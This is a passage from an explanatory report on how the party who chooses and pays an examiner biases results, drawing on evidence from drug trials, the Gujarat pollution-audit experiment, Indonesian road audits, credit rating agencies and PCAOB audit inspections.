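Company-funded studies were 1.27 times as likely as independent studies to find that the product worked (95 per cent confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). If half of independent studies found that a product worked, about 64 per cent of company-funded studies would too. Cochrane rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for results and low for conclusions. There were too few data on harmful side effects to tell whether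 funding made a difference.

The usual flaws in trial design do not explain the gap. Cochrane found no difference between company-funded and other studies in how they assigned patients, how completely they followed them up, or whether they reported outcomes selectively. Company-funded studies were better at blinding. But their conclusions agreed with their results less often than other studies' conclusions did, so some of the bias came from how the authors described their results.

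Companies might also get better results because they pay for trials only of promising drugs, which makes raw success rates hard to interpret. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* reports that results favoured the sponsor in 92 per cent of the trials funded only by industry and 80 per cent of those with mixed funding, but some of the drugs tested were no doubt very good.

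Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, compared psychiatric trials that tested the same combinations of drugs but had different sponsors. A drug appeared substantially more effective when its manufacturer had paid for the trial. The antidepressant Effexor beat its rival Prozac in 12 of 14 trials funded solely by Effexor's maker, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Three trials are too few to prove much about Effexor, but Oostrom found the same tendency across her data. The failure to publish unfavourable results was an important cause, whereas the observable features of the trials did not explain the difference.

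Companies must submit trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), the American drug regulator, even if they never publish them. *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2022) compared the FDA's records with medical journals for four newer antidepressants. Of 30 trials, 15 had positive outcomes and 15 negative. Six of the negative trials were never published, and two were published as if they had been positive. Assuming all the positive trials were published, 17 of the 24 trials in journals (71 per cent) appeared successful, compared with 15 of the 30 in the FDA's records (50 per cent).

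Even if every published trial passed a careful inspection, the missing trials could still mislead readers. Journals accurately presented 47 per cent of the negative trials of newer antidepressants, up from 11 per cent for older ones. Oostrom suggests that registering trials before they begin may reduce the bias, because outsiders can then see which results are missing. None of these studies establishes exactly how much of the sponsorship effect comes from unpublished trials and how much from choices made within trials.

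### When honesty pays

The German banks' estimates were reasonably accurate when they had no consequences for the banks, so self-assessments are not always too favourable. Some regulators have tried to give organisations an incentive to report honestly even when their findings are unfavourable.

Begley and colleagues summarise the work of the legal economists Kaplow and Shavell (1994), who showed that offenders may report themselves if they can exchange an uncertain, heavy penalty for a certain, lighter one. Suppose a factory that breaks a pollution rule has a 20 per cent chance of being caught and fined $100,000. If it stays silent, its expected fine is $20,000. If the regulator fines those who confess only $15,000, the factory does better to confess, and the regulator saves the cost of finding the violation. The offer works only if detection is likely enough. If the chance of being caught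 fell to 10 per cent, the expected fine for staying silent would be $10,000, which is less than the fine for confessing.

Reporting risk honestly is less attractive for a bank, because it then needs more capital immediately, perhaps when capital is most expensive. Any penalty for understating its risk comes later, when the bank may find capital easier to raise.

Under a US Environmental Protection Agency policy of the kind that Kaplow and Shavell described, a company that finds a violation, reports it promptly and corrects it can avoid some or all of the punitive part of the fine. *Coerced Confessions* (Short and Toffel, 2008) found that such voluntary reporting depended partly on outside pressure. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if they had recently faced enforcement measures, and if they received immunity from prosecution for what they disclosed.

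In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Toffel and Short found that companies that reported violations and committed to self-policing later improved both their compliance and their environmental performance. This suggests that regulators were right to shift their attention away from these companies. Because participation was voluntary, the result does not show that companies forced to report would also improve. Self-reports also include only the violations that a company has found and decided to disclose.

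Since 1976, pilots, air traffic controllers and mechanics in the United States have been able to report mistakes and near misses in confidence through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which is run by the space agency NASA. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, had begun collecting such reports a year earlier, but it handed the work to NASA because people were more likely to trust a body that could not punish them.

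NASA removes identifying details before it shares a report. The FAA does not use the reports for enforcement unless they involve accidents or crimes. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule can usually avoid a penalty by filing a report within ten days, so pilots have a reason to report, and they don't need their employer's permission.

The system is better at revealing hazards than at measuring them. Because people choose whether to report, more reports about a runway could mean that it has become more dangerous or that pilots have become more willing to report problems there. To find out how often a hazard occurs, airlines and regulators need measurements that don't depend on anyone's decision to report, such as data recorded automatically during flights.

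## Field experiments that changed how organisations are audited

Since 1996, the Indian state of Gujarat has made factories hire outside auditors to check their pollution, rather than trusting them to report it themselves. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested what happens when the factory no longer chooses or pays its auditor.

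### How factories bought their audits

Gujarat's High Court created the audit scheme because government inspections seemed to be failing. Plants that could pollute heavily had to hire a certified audit firm. The firm's staff visited each plant for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

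The formal safeguards were strict. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, its teams had to renew their certificates every two years, and it could lose its certification for filing inaccurate reports. A plant that filed no audit risked closure and the loss of its water and electricity.

Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, and people in the trade said a report could cost as little as 10,000. But Duflo and colleagues estimated that three visits to a textile plant, with proper sampling and laboratory work, cost about 40,000. Many auditors were evidently selling reports without taking all the measurements. The regulator considered the reports too inaccurate to use for enforcement and gave them little more than a formal review.

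### A new way to choose, pay and check auditors

The experiment covered all 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat that needed this kind of audit, most of them textile factories. The researchers randomly assigned 233 to a new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept it. The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a central fund. Staff from engineering colleges, which did not audit these plants, made unannounced visits to recheck a random 20 per cent of the auditors' readings, measuring the same pollutants at the same places, typically ten days after the auditor's visit.

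In the second year, auditors' pay also depended on how closely their readings matched the backchecks. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Late that year, the colleges also backchecked plants under the old system, where auditors had not been told to expect it. This let the researchers compare auditors' readings with a reference measure under both systems. The table's figures for all pollutants are calculated from the researchers' regression estimates.

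| Share of readings | Auditors | Backchecks |
|---|---|---|
| All pollutants, within the limit: old system | 85% | 56% |
| All pollutants, within the limit: new system | 67% | 62% |
| Airborne particles, just under the limit: old system | 73% | 19% |
| Airborne particles, just under the limit: new system | 39% | 14% |

Pollution varies from day to day, so a single mismatch between an audit and a backcheck proves little, but over hundreds of readings honest errors should roughly cancel out. Under the old system, the share of readings within the limit was 29 percentage points higher in the audits than in the backchecks, and Duflo and colleagues conclude that 29 per cent of audits falsely reported compliance. The reform cut this gap by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 points.

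Under the old system, 59 per cent of the backchecks for airborne particles were above the limit, compared with 7 per cent of the auditors' readings. This difference suggests that the cluster of auditors' readings just under the limit came from false reporting. Accurate readings could also cluster there if plants reduced their pollution only as far as the law requires, or if the regulator set limits that most plants already met, but then the backchecks would have clustered there too.

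The backchecks also found more very clean plants than the auditors had reported. An auditor who only wanted to please a client would have had no reason to hide an excellent reading, so many of the false reports probably came from auditors who had taken no reading and made up a plausible number just under the limit, which would attract little attention.

### The same auditor under both systems

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 active in the second year, so Duflo and colleagues could compare each of these firms' reports under the two systems. A firm was 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as within the limit at a plant under the new system than at a plant under the old one. The difference across all firms was 15 points, so the reform did not work merely by attracting more honest auditors.

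A stricter test compares the same firms' errors under the two systems, measured against the backchecks. The improvement was still substantial, but the test used less data, so the estimate was too uncertain to rule out chance (p = 0.12).

These comparisons bear on the claim by Bazerman, Morgan and Loewenstein that even the most honest auditors can't be objective about companies that hire and pay them. Audit firms reported more pollution when the plant had not chosen them, did not pay them, and could not stop someone from checking their work. If they became partial simply by earning their income from factories, they should have favoured factories under both systems.

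This shows that audit firms' partiality can change with their incentives, but it doesn't show that an auditor can be impartial while the client hires and pays her, because the new system removed that arrangement. The comparison is also between firms, not individual auditors, and a firm with several teams may have sent different people to different plants.

Auditors also have less room for sincere bias in a pollution reading than in the disputed accounts and company valuations used in the laboratory experiments. An auditor who writes down a number without taking a sample knows it is made up. Financial incentives and monitoring can discourage such fabrication, but the Gujarat experiment provides little evidence on whether they would correct an honest misjudgement.

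### Why the effects of the four parts cannot be separated

Every plant under the new system received the whole package of assigned auditors, flat fees from a central fund, backchecks and, in the second year, pay for accuracy. For auditors, the reform removed the threat of dismissal and raised the chance of exposure at the same time. Testing every combination of the four parts would have meant dividing the plants into 16 groups of about 30, too few in each group for useful estimates.

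Duflo and colleagues also argue that the parts of the reform depend on one another. If nobody checks the readings, an auditor can take a higher fee without reporting more accurately. If plants still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency wins business even with backchecks. An assigned auditor whose fee does not cover the cost of sampling has little reason to take samples.

Some evidence exists on the individual parts of the new system. Reported pollution at plants under that system fell during the first year, then jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when auditors began to be paid for accuracy at the start of the second. Nothing similar happened at the other plants. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more truthful, but the bonus began at all the new-system plants at once, so another change at the same time could have contributed.

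The evidence on backchecks is more tentative. When the colleges began checking plants under the old system, audit firms that had recently undergone a backcheck reported more accurately at those plants. The firms may have realised that someone could now check their work there too.

Higher income alone probably doesn't explain the improvement. An audit firm working under both systems had the extra money whichever plant it was auditing, yet it reported differently at plants under the new system than at plants under the old one. The new fee was also only 21,000 rupees above the average price under the old system, less than the extra 26,000 rupees that Duflo and colleagues estimate it cost to do the work properly.

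### What the plants did about their pollution

About six months after the last audits, surveyors found that pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower at plants under the new audit system than at plants under the old one.

Biochemical oxygen demand measures how much oxygen waste water will take from a river. In the backchecks, it averaged 191 milligrams per litre, with a standard deviation of 203, at plants whose waste water received no further treatment elsewhere. The legal limit was 30. A fall of 0.21 standard deviations would be about 43 milligrams per litre, which is more than the limit itself but would still leave the average at about five times the limit.

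The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. Most of the fall in emissions was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was small and not statistically significant.

The reductions were concentrated among the dirtiest plants, which makes the average sensitive to a few extreme readings. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1 per cent of readings, the estimated fall shrank from 0.21 to 0.11 standard deviations. They think the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had histories of violations and other very high samples.

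The regulator's penalties probably explain why the dirtiest plants responded most. In its records, plants less than 50 per cent over a limit received a closure warning or lost their electricity in under 10 per cent of cases, compared with over 70 per cent for plants at more than ten times the limit. So an accurate report put a very dirty plant at much greater risk of these penalties than a plant slightly over the limit. Where a regulator ignores audit reports, better auditing might not change what plants do.

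Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and that the resulting fall in pollution was worth about $7,300 per plant, though they call these numbers far from definitive. The reform did not significantly change the share of plants that filed no audit in a given year, which was around 30 per cent. Auditors still arranged their visits in advance, so a plant could run its pollution controls just for the visit.

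The results may also depend on a cooperative regulator. According to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India*, a brief from 3ie, one of the study's funders, the Gujarat board approved the changes and had members on the study team. The experiment also lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the people doing the backchecks might start to collude with the auditors they were checking.

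### Why more inspections achieved less

The same four economists also tested a simpler remedy, more frequent government inspections, alongside the audit reform. In *The Value of Regulatory Discretion*, published five years later, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2018) doubled the inspection rate at randomly chosen plants, and compliance rose only slightly.

The proposed explanation is that the extra visits went to the wrong plants. When the regulator chose where to inspect, it concentrated on the plants it suspected of polluting most. Half the plants received less than one inspection a year, while the worst suspects might receive ten. The randomly assigned visits found fewer extreme violators, and a regulator that reserves its harshest penalties for extreme violations will seldom take costly action against the rest.

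The researchers modelled how the regulator picks its targets, using data from the experiment to estimate the model, so that they could separate the effect of more visits from the effect of choosing them at random. In their simulations, inspections chosen by the regulator reduced pollution three times as much as the same number of random ones. This ratio depends on the model as well as the experiment.

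Even so, the regulator had poor information about plants' pollution. Inspectors could use more accurate audits to decide which plants to visit. The audit reform gave the regulator more accurate readings without any additional government visits. The extra inspections mostly went to plants that were unlikely to be penalised.

In one experiment, assigning auditors to plants at random stopped the plants from choosing a lenient one, but in the other, selecting plants for inspection at random made no use of what the regulator already knew about them. Random inspection might still work better for a regulator that plants could bribe or predict.

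### Digging up village roads

Corrupt officials can bribe government auditors, so more audits might only mean that more people share the proceeds. In *Monitoring Corruption*, Olken (2007) tested whether audits would still reduce corruption in 608 Indonesian villages that were about to surface a dirt road. The money for each road, typically about $8,800, came from a national programme funded by a World Bank loan. Each village chose a team to buy materials, hire workers and account for the spending.

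Normally the central government's audit agency had about a 4 per cent chance of auditing a project. In 283 of the villages, officials learned before construction began that an audit was certain and that the auditors would read out their findings at a public meeting. Olken randomised by subdistrict rather than by village because officials who heard of an audit nearby might have expected one too.

To find out how much money had gone missing, Olken needed to know what each road had actually cost. Engineers dug ten holes, each 40 centimetres square, in every road and measured the sand, rock and gravel. Surveyors asked suppliers and recent buyers about prices, and workers about their pay. Some material disappears even when everyone is honest (sand blows off trucks, for example), so the researchers built four short test roads with known quantities of material and measured the normal losses.

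In villages with the usual low chance of an audit, 27.7 per cent of the spending on the main road materials and labour was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent where an audit was certain. Olken puts the reduction at about eight percentage points, though his estimates vary with the statistical method and one is as low as 4.8. The officials had exaggerated the quantities they bought rather than the prices. This makes sense if they wanted to avoid detection, since an auditor can easily look up the price of gravel but would struggle to see how much of it is in a finished road.

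The threat of an audit seems to have caused most of the improvement. Villages audited both during and after construction did no better than those audited only at the end, after the engineers had finished measuring. Yet nearly a fifth of the money was still missing where officials knew that auditors were coming.

The audit results help to explain this. Auditors found problems in 90 per cent of the villages, but most were procedural, such as badly kept ledgers or missing receipts. Villages with better administrative scores had less money missing, but a missing receipt doesn't prove theft, and village officials were rarely criminally prosecuted. The audits had their largest effect where the village head faced an election within two years and so had more to lose from public exposure.

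Officials also seem to have found another way to benefit. In audited villages, more of the project's jobs went to their relatives, and the auditors did not check hiring. A narrow audit can therefore shift misconduct to areas it does not cover, so the fall in missing money may overstate the fall in corruption.

Olken also tested supervision by villagers. In some villages, he arranged for hundreds of invitations to the project's accountability meetings to be handed out, and in others he added an anonymous comment form to the invitations. Attendance rose by about 40 per cent, but the average effect on missing money was small and not statistically significant. Invitations reduced missing wages, which villagers had a personal reason to watch, but not missing materials. The comment forms helped only when schools handed them out, which stopped village leaders from steering them to their supporters.

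### Random visits in California and Brazil

Safety inspectors often visit a workplace after an accident or complaint, so simply comparing inspected workplaces with others can make inspections look linked to injuries. California's safety regulator also chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random for inspection. In *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss*, Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012) compared 409 of these with 409 similar workplaces that were eligible but not chosen.

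Injuries fell by 9.4 per cent at the inspected workplaces relative to the others, and their cost fell by 26 per cent. The researchers found no sign that inspections led employers to cut jobs or go out of business. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the fall in injuries is about 2 to 18 per cent, so the true benefit could be quite small. The comparison also doesn't separate the effects of the inspector's advice, the fines and the fear of another visit. Still, random inspections can evidently work in some settings, so the disappointing result in Gujarat isn't a general argument against them.

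Brazil's federal government has used lotteries to choose municipalities for audits of how they spend federal money. In *Do Government Audits Reduce Corruption?*, Avis, Ferraz and Finan (2018) compared municipalities that had already been audited with others receiving their first audit. A previous audit reduced later corruption by 8 per cent and made subsequent legal action 20 per cent more likely. They attribute most of the reduction in corruption to officials' greater fear of legal and other non-electoral penalties.

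The Brazilian study has a weaker measure of misconduct than Olken's. It relies on what the government's auditors found, whereas Olken's engineers measured the roads independently of the auditors. Officials who have been audited once may learn to hide misconduct better, and auditors would then record an improvement that had not happened.

### Risks that nobody can backcheck

Random assignment gives these experiments an advantage over the records of banks and drug trials. Gujarat's plants did not choose their audit system, so differences between the plants are unlikely to explain why auditors reported more honestly under one system than the other. But random assignment can't show that the same rules would work in another industry, particularly one where the risk is harder to measure.

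These experiments studied outcomes that could be checked or counted. In Gujarat, an engineer could return to the same chimney with the same kind of instrument. In Indonesia, the gravel was still in the road when Olken's team arrived. People agreed on what to measure and roughly how. In California, injuries were common enough to count. None of these conditions holds for a new product whose worst failures are rare or have never happened.

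Suppose a regulator had assigned an examiner to Fisher-Price's Rock 'n Play, paid her from a central fund, and sent a second team to backcheck her result by repeating the company's home trial with another 62 infants. Both trials would have been far too small to detect the danger, yet the second team would have confirmed her result, and a bonus for accuracy would have rewarded her for the match. Such a bonus could even discourage a better test, since an examiner who used a different method would risk disagreeing with the backcheck.

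A regulator could assign examiners and pay them centrally even for risks that nobody can yet measure well, because neither step requires a reference measure. But the Gujarat experiment combined these steps with backchecks, so it can't show how much of the improvement would have occurred without them.

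## Markets in which the examined party pays the examiner

Outside experiments like Gujarat's, most examined organisations choose and pay their examiners. A company with sound accounts may pick a strict auditor to demonstrate this, while one with something to hide may look for a lenient auditor, so differences between auditors' findings partly reflect differences between their clients. The more convincing studies compare two examiners of the same thing, or use a rule that neither the client nor the examiner chose.

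### Managers and auditors on the same controls

Larger American companies assess their own financial controls every year, then pay an auditor to assess them again. Internal controls are the routines that keep errors and theft out of the accounts, such as requiring a second signature on large payments. Section 404(a) of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, passed in 2002 after Enron's collapse, requires managers to report whether these controls work. Section 404(b) requires the auditor to test them and give a separate opinion. The most serious kind of flaw is a "material weakness", which leaves a reasonable possibility that a significant error in the accounts will go unnoticed. How a company grades a flaw matters a great deal, because it must publish material weaknesses but can keep lesser flaws private.

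Bedard and Graham (2011) used audit records to see who had found each flaw in companies' controls. Auditors had found about three quarters of the flaws still uncorrected at year end, mostly by testing the controls. Managers also tended to grade flaws as less serious than the auditors did. Both had examined the same companies, so the gap can't be due to stricter auditors having worse clients.

The count probably overstates the auditors' contribution. Flaws that managers found early enough to fix dropped out of it, and managers who expected an audit may have left some of the searching to the auditor. There is also no reference measure for the grades, and auditors have a reason to grade harshly because they risk a lawsuit if they call a serious flaw minor.

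Small companies provide evidence of what happens without an auditor's check on internal controls. According to *Internal Controls* (2013), by GAO, the audit office of the US Congress, a 2010 law exempted companies with less than $75 million of shares in public hands from this check, though their managers still have to report on the controls. Ge, Koester and McVay (2017), in *Benefits and costs of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404(b) exemption*, estimated that being exempt saved small companies $388 million in audit fees from 2007 to 2014. But some of these companies failed to disclose that their controls were ineffective. Ge and her co-authors estimate that the problems these companies left unfixed reduced operating performance by $719 million, nearly twice the saving in fees. Misreporting also delayed a $935 million fall in the companies' market value. The two figures shouldn't be added, because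 a delayed fall in share prices hurts people who buy too early but helps those who sell to them.

The law set the threshold for exemption, so companies did not choose whether to be exempt, though one near the threshold could try to stay below it. The costs of exemption are harder to estimate than the saving in fees, because no auditor had tested the exempt companies' controls and the researchers had to infer which managers had reported wrongly.

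*Is SOX 404(A) management internal control reporting an effective alternative* gives a more favourable picture of self-assessment. It covers companies worth less than $150 million. When the smaller ones had to start reporting on their own controls, they became less likely to misstate their accounts, and they improved more than slightly larger companies that also needed an auditor's opinion. Having to publish an assessment may have made managers look for problems they had ignored. However, the larger companies had come under the rules about three years earlier and may already have fixed the easiest problems. The result suggests that compulsory self-assessment can help, but not that an auditor would have added nothing at the smaller companies.

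Even an auditor's opinion is a weak guide to the gravest problem, fraud. Accounting Today's *Internal control weaknesses correlate with financial fraud* describes a study of 14,000 audit opinions on controls at large and midsized companies. Just under 30 per cent of the frauds that came to light followed an auditor's report of a material weakness within the previous three years, and most such reports were not followed by a known fraud.

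In May 2026 the SEC proposed extending the exemption from the auditor's opinion on controls to all companies with less than $2 billion of shares in public hands, according to Ho's *SEC Proposes Expanding Sarbanes-Oxley Auditor Attestation Exemptions, Other Reforms to Boost IPOs*. Cooley (2026), a law firm, notes that managers would still have to assess their own controls and that ordinary audits of the accounts would continue. The SEC estimates that the exemption would cover 80.8 per cent of companies filing on domestic forms but only 6.5 per cent of the value of publicly held shares, as Hunton's *SEC Proposes Changes to Public Company Filer Status Framework* reports.

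An exempt company can still choose to pay for the auditor's opinion. In 2013 GAO recommended that the SEC consider requiring companies to disclose whether they had obtained one. This could help investors draw the kind of inference Grossman described, because a company without an opinion would have to say so.

### Two teams at one rating agency

Since the 1970s, borrowers have usually paid the agencies that rate their debts. Before the 2008 financial crisis, agencies rated thousands of collateralised debt obligations (CDOs). A bank creates a CDO by pooling debts and selling slices of the pool, called tranches. The top tranche has the first claim on repayments, so it could receive the best rating, AAA, even when many of the underlying debts were risky.

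Griffin and Tang (2011), in *Did Credit Rating Agencies Make Unbiased Assumptions on CDOs?*, found that an agency's ratings department made more favourable assumptions than its surveillance department. The ratings department graded new CDOs, while the surveillance department monitored them afterwards and had different financial incentives. Both departments assessed the same CDOs, so the difference can't have arisen because issuers with safer products chose a different agency.

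Griffin and Tang tested whether the CDOs had become riskier between the two assessments, and found that changes in the pool of debts, long gaps between reports and the market's collapse in 2007 did not explain the difference. They also found that the agency was more likely to downgrade a CDO later if the ratings department had assessed it more favourably than the surveillance department had. The surveillance staff may have been reluctant to contradict their colleagues, in which case the difference between the departments understates the bias.

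In *Did Subjectivity Play a Role in CDO Credit Ratings?* (2012), Griffin and Tang examined 916 CDOs and found that a leading credit rating agency often allowed a larger AAA tranche than its main model supported. For example, if the model supported an AAA rating for 60 per cent of a $500 million CDO and the agency allowed 70 per cent, the issuer could sell another $50 million as AAA.

Analysts' adjustments to the model's results were largest where the model supported the smallest AAA tranches, and the usual determinants of risk did little to explain them. CDOs with larger adjustments were later downgraded more severely. Analysts may have good reasons to depart from a model, since it can miss things they know, but if these adjustments had added useful information, the adjusted ratings should have held up at least as well as the others.

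### When borrowers pay instead of investors

Rating agencies once sold their ratings to investors. Moody's began charging issuers in 1970, and Standard & Poor's (S&P) followed in 1974. Jiang, Stanford and Xie (2012) used the years between the two changes to test whether who pays affects the ratings. While Moody's charged issuers and S&P still charged investors, S&P gave lower ratings than Moody's to the same bonds. After S&P began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the gap disappeared.

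Comparing ratings of the same bonds avoids most of the selection problem. S&P's ratings could still have risen for another reason, such as S&P deciding that it had been too strict. But they rose only for bonds that created a greater conflict of interest, because they promised larger fees or had lower credit quality. A general change of policy would probably have raised ratings more widely. The comparison does not show which agency's ratings were more accurate.

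An agency paid by investors may also have a conflict of interest. A fund that already owns a bond loses money when an agency downgrades it, and some funds can hold only bonds above a certain grade. If a few such funds provide much of the agency's income, it has a reason to please them.

### Competition for customers who want to pass

Competition usually improves what a customer cares about. The customers of an examiner often want a pass, so competition can make examiners more lenient.

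New York drivers choose and pay the garage that tests their car's emissions. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Garages with more competitors passed cars at higher rates and were more likely to lose customers whose cars they failed. Garages had limited room to compete on price, but they could attract customers by being lenient, which was illegal and left more polluting cars on the road. New garages appear to have used leniency to establish themselves.

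Because drivers and garages choose each other, garages with more competitors might test cleaner cars, which could explain their higher pass rates. It would not explain why these garages were also more likely to lose a customer after failing a car. That fits with competition putting pressure on garages, because a driver with other garages nearby can easily go elsewhere next time. Leniency can also attract the worst cars, which would lower a lenient garage's pass rate and make the effect of competition look smaller than it was.

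Credit rating agencies seem to have responded to competition in a similar way. Becker and Milbourn (2011) found that where a third agency, Fitch, gained more market share from Moody's and S&P, the two older agencies' ratings rose and became worse at predicting defaults. Fitch may have grown fastest where ratings were already becoming less reliable. To reduce this problem, Becker and Milbourn compared industries in which its share grew by different amounts.

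Benmelech and Dlugosz (2009), in *The Credit Rating Crisis*, looked for signs of the ratings shopping that Bolton and his co-authors modelled. Tranches with a single rating were more likely to be downgraded, as one would expect if issuers had left out less favourable opinions. But more than 80 per cent of tranches had ratings from two or three agencies, so shopping could explain only part of the crisis.

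Griffin, Nickerson and Tang, in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, found that AAA CDO tranches rated by both Moody's and S&P defaulted more often than those rated by only one, although investors had paid extra for the second rating. The agencies also raised their ratings beyond what their models supported when a competitor had made more lenient assumptions. Griffin and his co-authors call this catering. If it was common, a second AAA rating could mean that one agency had lowered its standards to match the other, and would give investors little new information.

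The two studies conflict less than they appear to, because one counted downgrades and the other counted defaults. Issuers could also have shopped for ratings while agencies catered to them. In both studies, issuers helped decide how many ratings a tranche had, and they may have sought a second rating for the products that were hardest to sell. How agencies reacted to their competitors' assumptions is therefore better evidence of catering than the default rates are.

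Competition from an agency with a different source of income may have improved S&P's ratings. Xia (2014) found that after Egan-Jones, an agency paid by investors, began to rate a company, S&P's ratings of that company responded more closely to changes in its risk. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, though, and it may have picked those about which new information was emerging anyway. Even so, the contrast with Fitch's effect suggests that who pays the new competitor matters as well as how many competitors there are.

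### Who visits the factory

Western brands often hire auditors to check working conditions at the factories that supply them. *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 of these audits at almost 6,000 suppliers worldwide. Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier had paid for the audit than when the buyer had.

They also reported fewer when someone on the team had audited the factory before. This fits the argument by Moore, Tetlock and colleagues that a new auditor has no earlier decisions to defend. Auditors may also find it harder to criticise people they have got to know, or the factory may have offered them favours. The audit reports don't show which explanation is right.

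Teams with more training or experience also reported more violations, and all-male teams reported fewer than teams that included a woman. *Monitoring the Monitors* (2014), a summary of an earlier version published by the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, adds that training in auditing made a difference but higher educational qualifications did not. Short and her co-authors see the results as support for rotating auditors, so that none stays with a factory for long. A brand that did this would still need to send experienced auditors, because inexperience could cancel out the benefit of a fresh look.

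Factories differ greatly in how many rules they break, and a brand might send its best auditors to the factories it trusts least. To reduce the effect of both on its results, *What Brands Can Do to Monitor Factory* (2016) compares what different teams reported at the same factory. But a factory may change between visits. Returning auditors always come after an earlier audit, so the factory may already have fixed what the first team found. Separating the effect of the auditors' familiarity from real improvement requires comparing them with new auditors who also came on a later visit.

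The comparison between audits paid for by buyers and those paid for by factories is more doubtful. Buyers may be more likely to pay for an audit when they suspect a factory of breaking the rules, so their auditors would find more violations even if every auditor were impartial. Comparing audits of the same factory helps only if different parties paid at different times, and even then a buyer may have started paying because something had gone wrong.

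The study also has no equivalent of Gujarat's backchecks. It treats a team that reports more violations as the better team, which is reasonable if auditors mostly err by missing violations. But a zealous auditor who reports trivial or mistaken violations would look better than she was. In Gujarat, the backchecks showed that auditors had exaggerated compliance, which makes it more plausible that low violation counts in supplier-paid audits reflect leniency.

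### Inspecting the auditors

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act also created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect auditors, who can't choose a different inspector. The PCAOB reviews parts of selected audits and publishes a report on each audit firm. Companies still choose and pay their auditors.

Lamoreaux (2016) studied the effect of these inspections by comparing auditors of foreign companies that list their shares in the United States. These companies often use auditors from their own countries, and some governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect those auditors. Auditors whom the PCAOB could inspect reported more material weaknesses and gave more warnings that a client might go out of business than auditors it could not inspect. The companies and auditors did not decide which governments would refuse, but those countries may have differed from the others in ways that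 also affected audits.

The PCAOB's main measure is the share of inspected audits with a "Part I.A" deficiency, meaning that the auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. For the four largest firms (the Big Four), the rate was 12 per cent in 2020, 16 per cent in 2021 and 26 per cent in both 2022 and 2023 (Ho, *Preliminary Inspection Results Show Improvement for Large Audit Firms This Year*). It then fell sharply, and the table shows the latest rates, from a PCAOB staff report on 780 audits, as cited in Jha (2026), *PCAOB report shows continued audit quality improvement in 2025*.

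| Audit firms | Deficiency rate, 2024 | Deficiency rate, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| US, Big Four | 20% | 8% |
| US, outside the global networks, inspected every year | 52% | 18% |
| US, outside the global networks, inspected less often | 53% | 32% |
| Other countries, in the global networks | 24% | 26% |
| Other countries, outside the global networks | 76% | 58% |
| All inspected firms | 38% | 23% |

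These rates don't apply to audits in general. The PCAOB chooses most of the audits it inspects because they look risky, as Thomson Reuters points out. The Center for Audit Quality, which represents the audit industry, says a deficiency does not necessarily mean the company's accounts were wrong. An auditor who checks too little can still sign off on accurate accounts.

The fall in 2025 could mean that auditors improved, or that inspectors chose easier audits or became more lenient. George Kramer, who worked as a lawyer at the PCAOB for 12 years, suspects leniency. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he calculates that if the recent trend had continued, the Big Four's rate would have been between 14 and 17 per cent, not 8. The rate at Ernst & Young (EY) fell from 37 per cent in 2023 to 28 per cent in 2024 and 5 per cent in 2025. Kramer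 puts the odds of the overall Big Four improvement being due to chance at 1 in 14,000, but this calculation doesn't distinguish between better audits, easier selections and more lenient inspectors.

Kramer's reasons for suspecting that findings were removed are circumstantial. The SEC oversees the PCAOB, and under the second Trump administration it replaced all but one of the board's members and cut the budget. Audit firms can contest findings privately before a report appears, and in July 2026 a large law firm wrote that there had never been a better time to do so. The PCAOB's new chairman and the SEC's chief accountant both used to work for EY. Kramer doesn't claim to know that anyone removed findings, and he calls any answer speculative. The law keeps drafts and challenges confidential, so readers of the published reports can't tell what, if anything, was removed.

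Other figures give each side some support. Small American audit firms also improved, though they have far less political influence than the Big Four. The rate for foreign members of the global networks rose slightly, which probably would not have happened if inspectors had become more lenient towards everyone. The PCAOB also continued to find fault with most of the brokerage audits it inspected (66 per cent in 2025), according to Bloomberg Tax's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). But the results for small firms and brokerage audits do not show whether inspectors went easier on the Big Four in particular.

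Regulators elsewhere did not record a similar improvement that year. In Canada, CPAB (2026), the national audit regulator, reported significant findings in 23 per cent of the files it inspected in 2025, compared with 24 per cent in 2024 and 34 per cent in 2023. An international survey of regulators found that the share of audits with at least one finding rose slightly in 2025, according to Accounting Today's *IFIAR sees global uptick in audit inspection problems*. The Big Four operate worldwide, so if new methods or technology had transformed their audits, one might expect some sign of it in other countries.

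Chairman Demetrios Logothetis said the PCAOB was working to identify what had produced the results. A second team could answer much of this question by inspecting a random sample of the same audits without knowing the first team's conclusions. Later corrections to companies' accounts would also help, although they take years to appear and many errors are never discovered.

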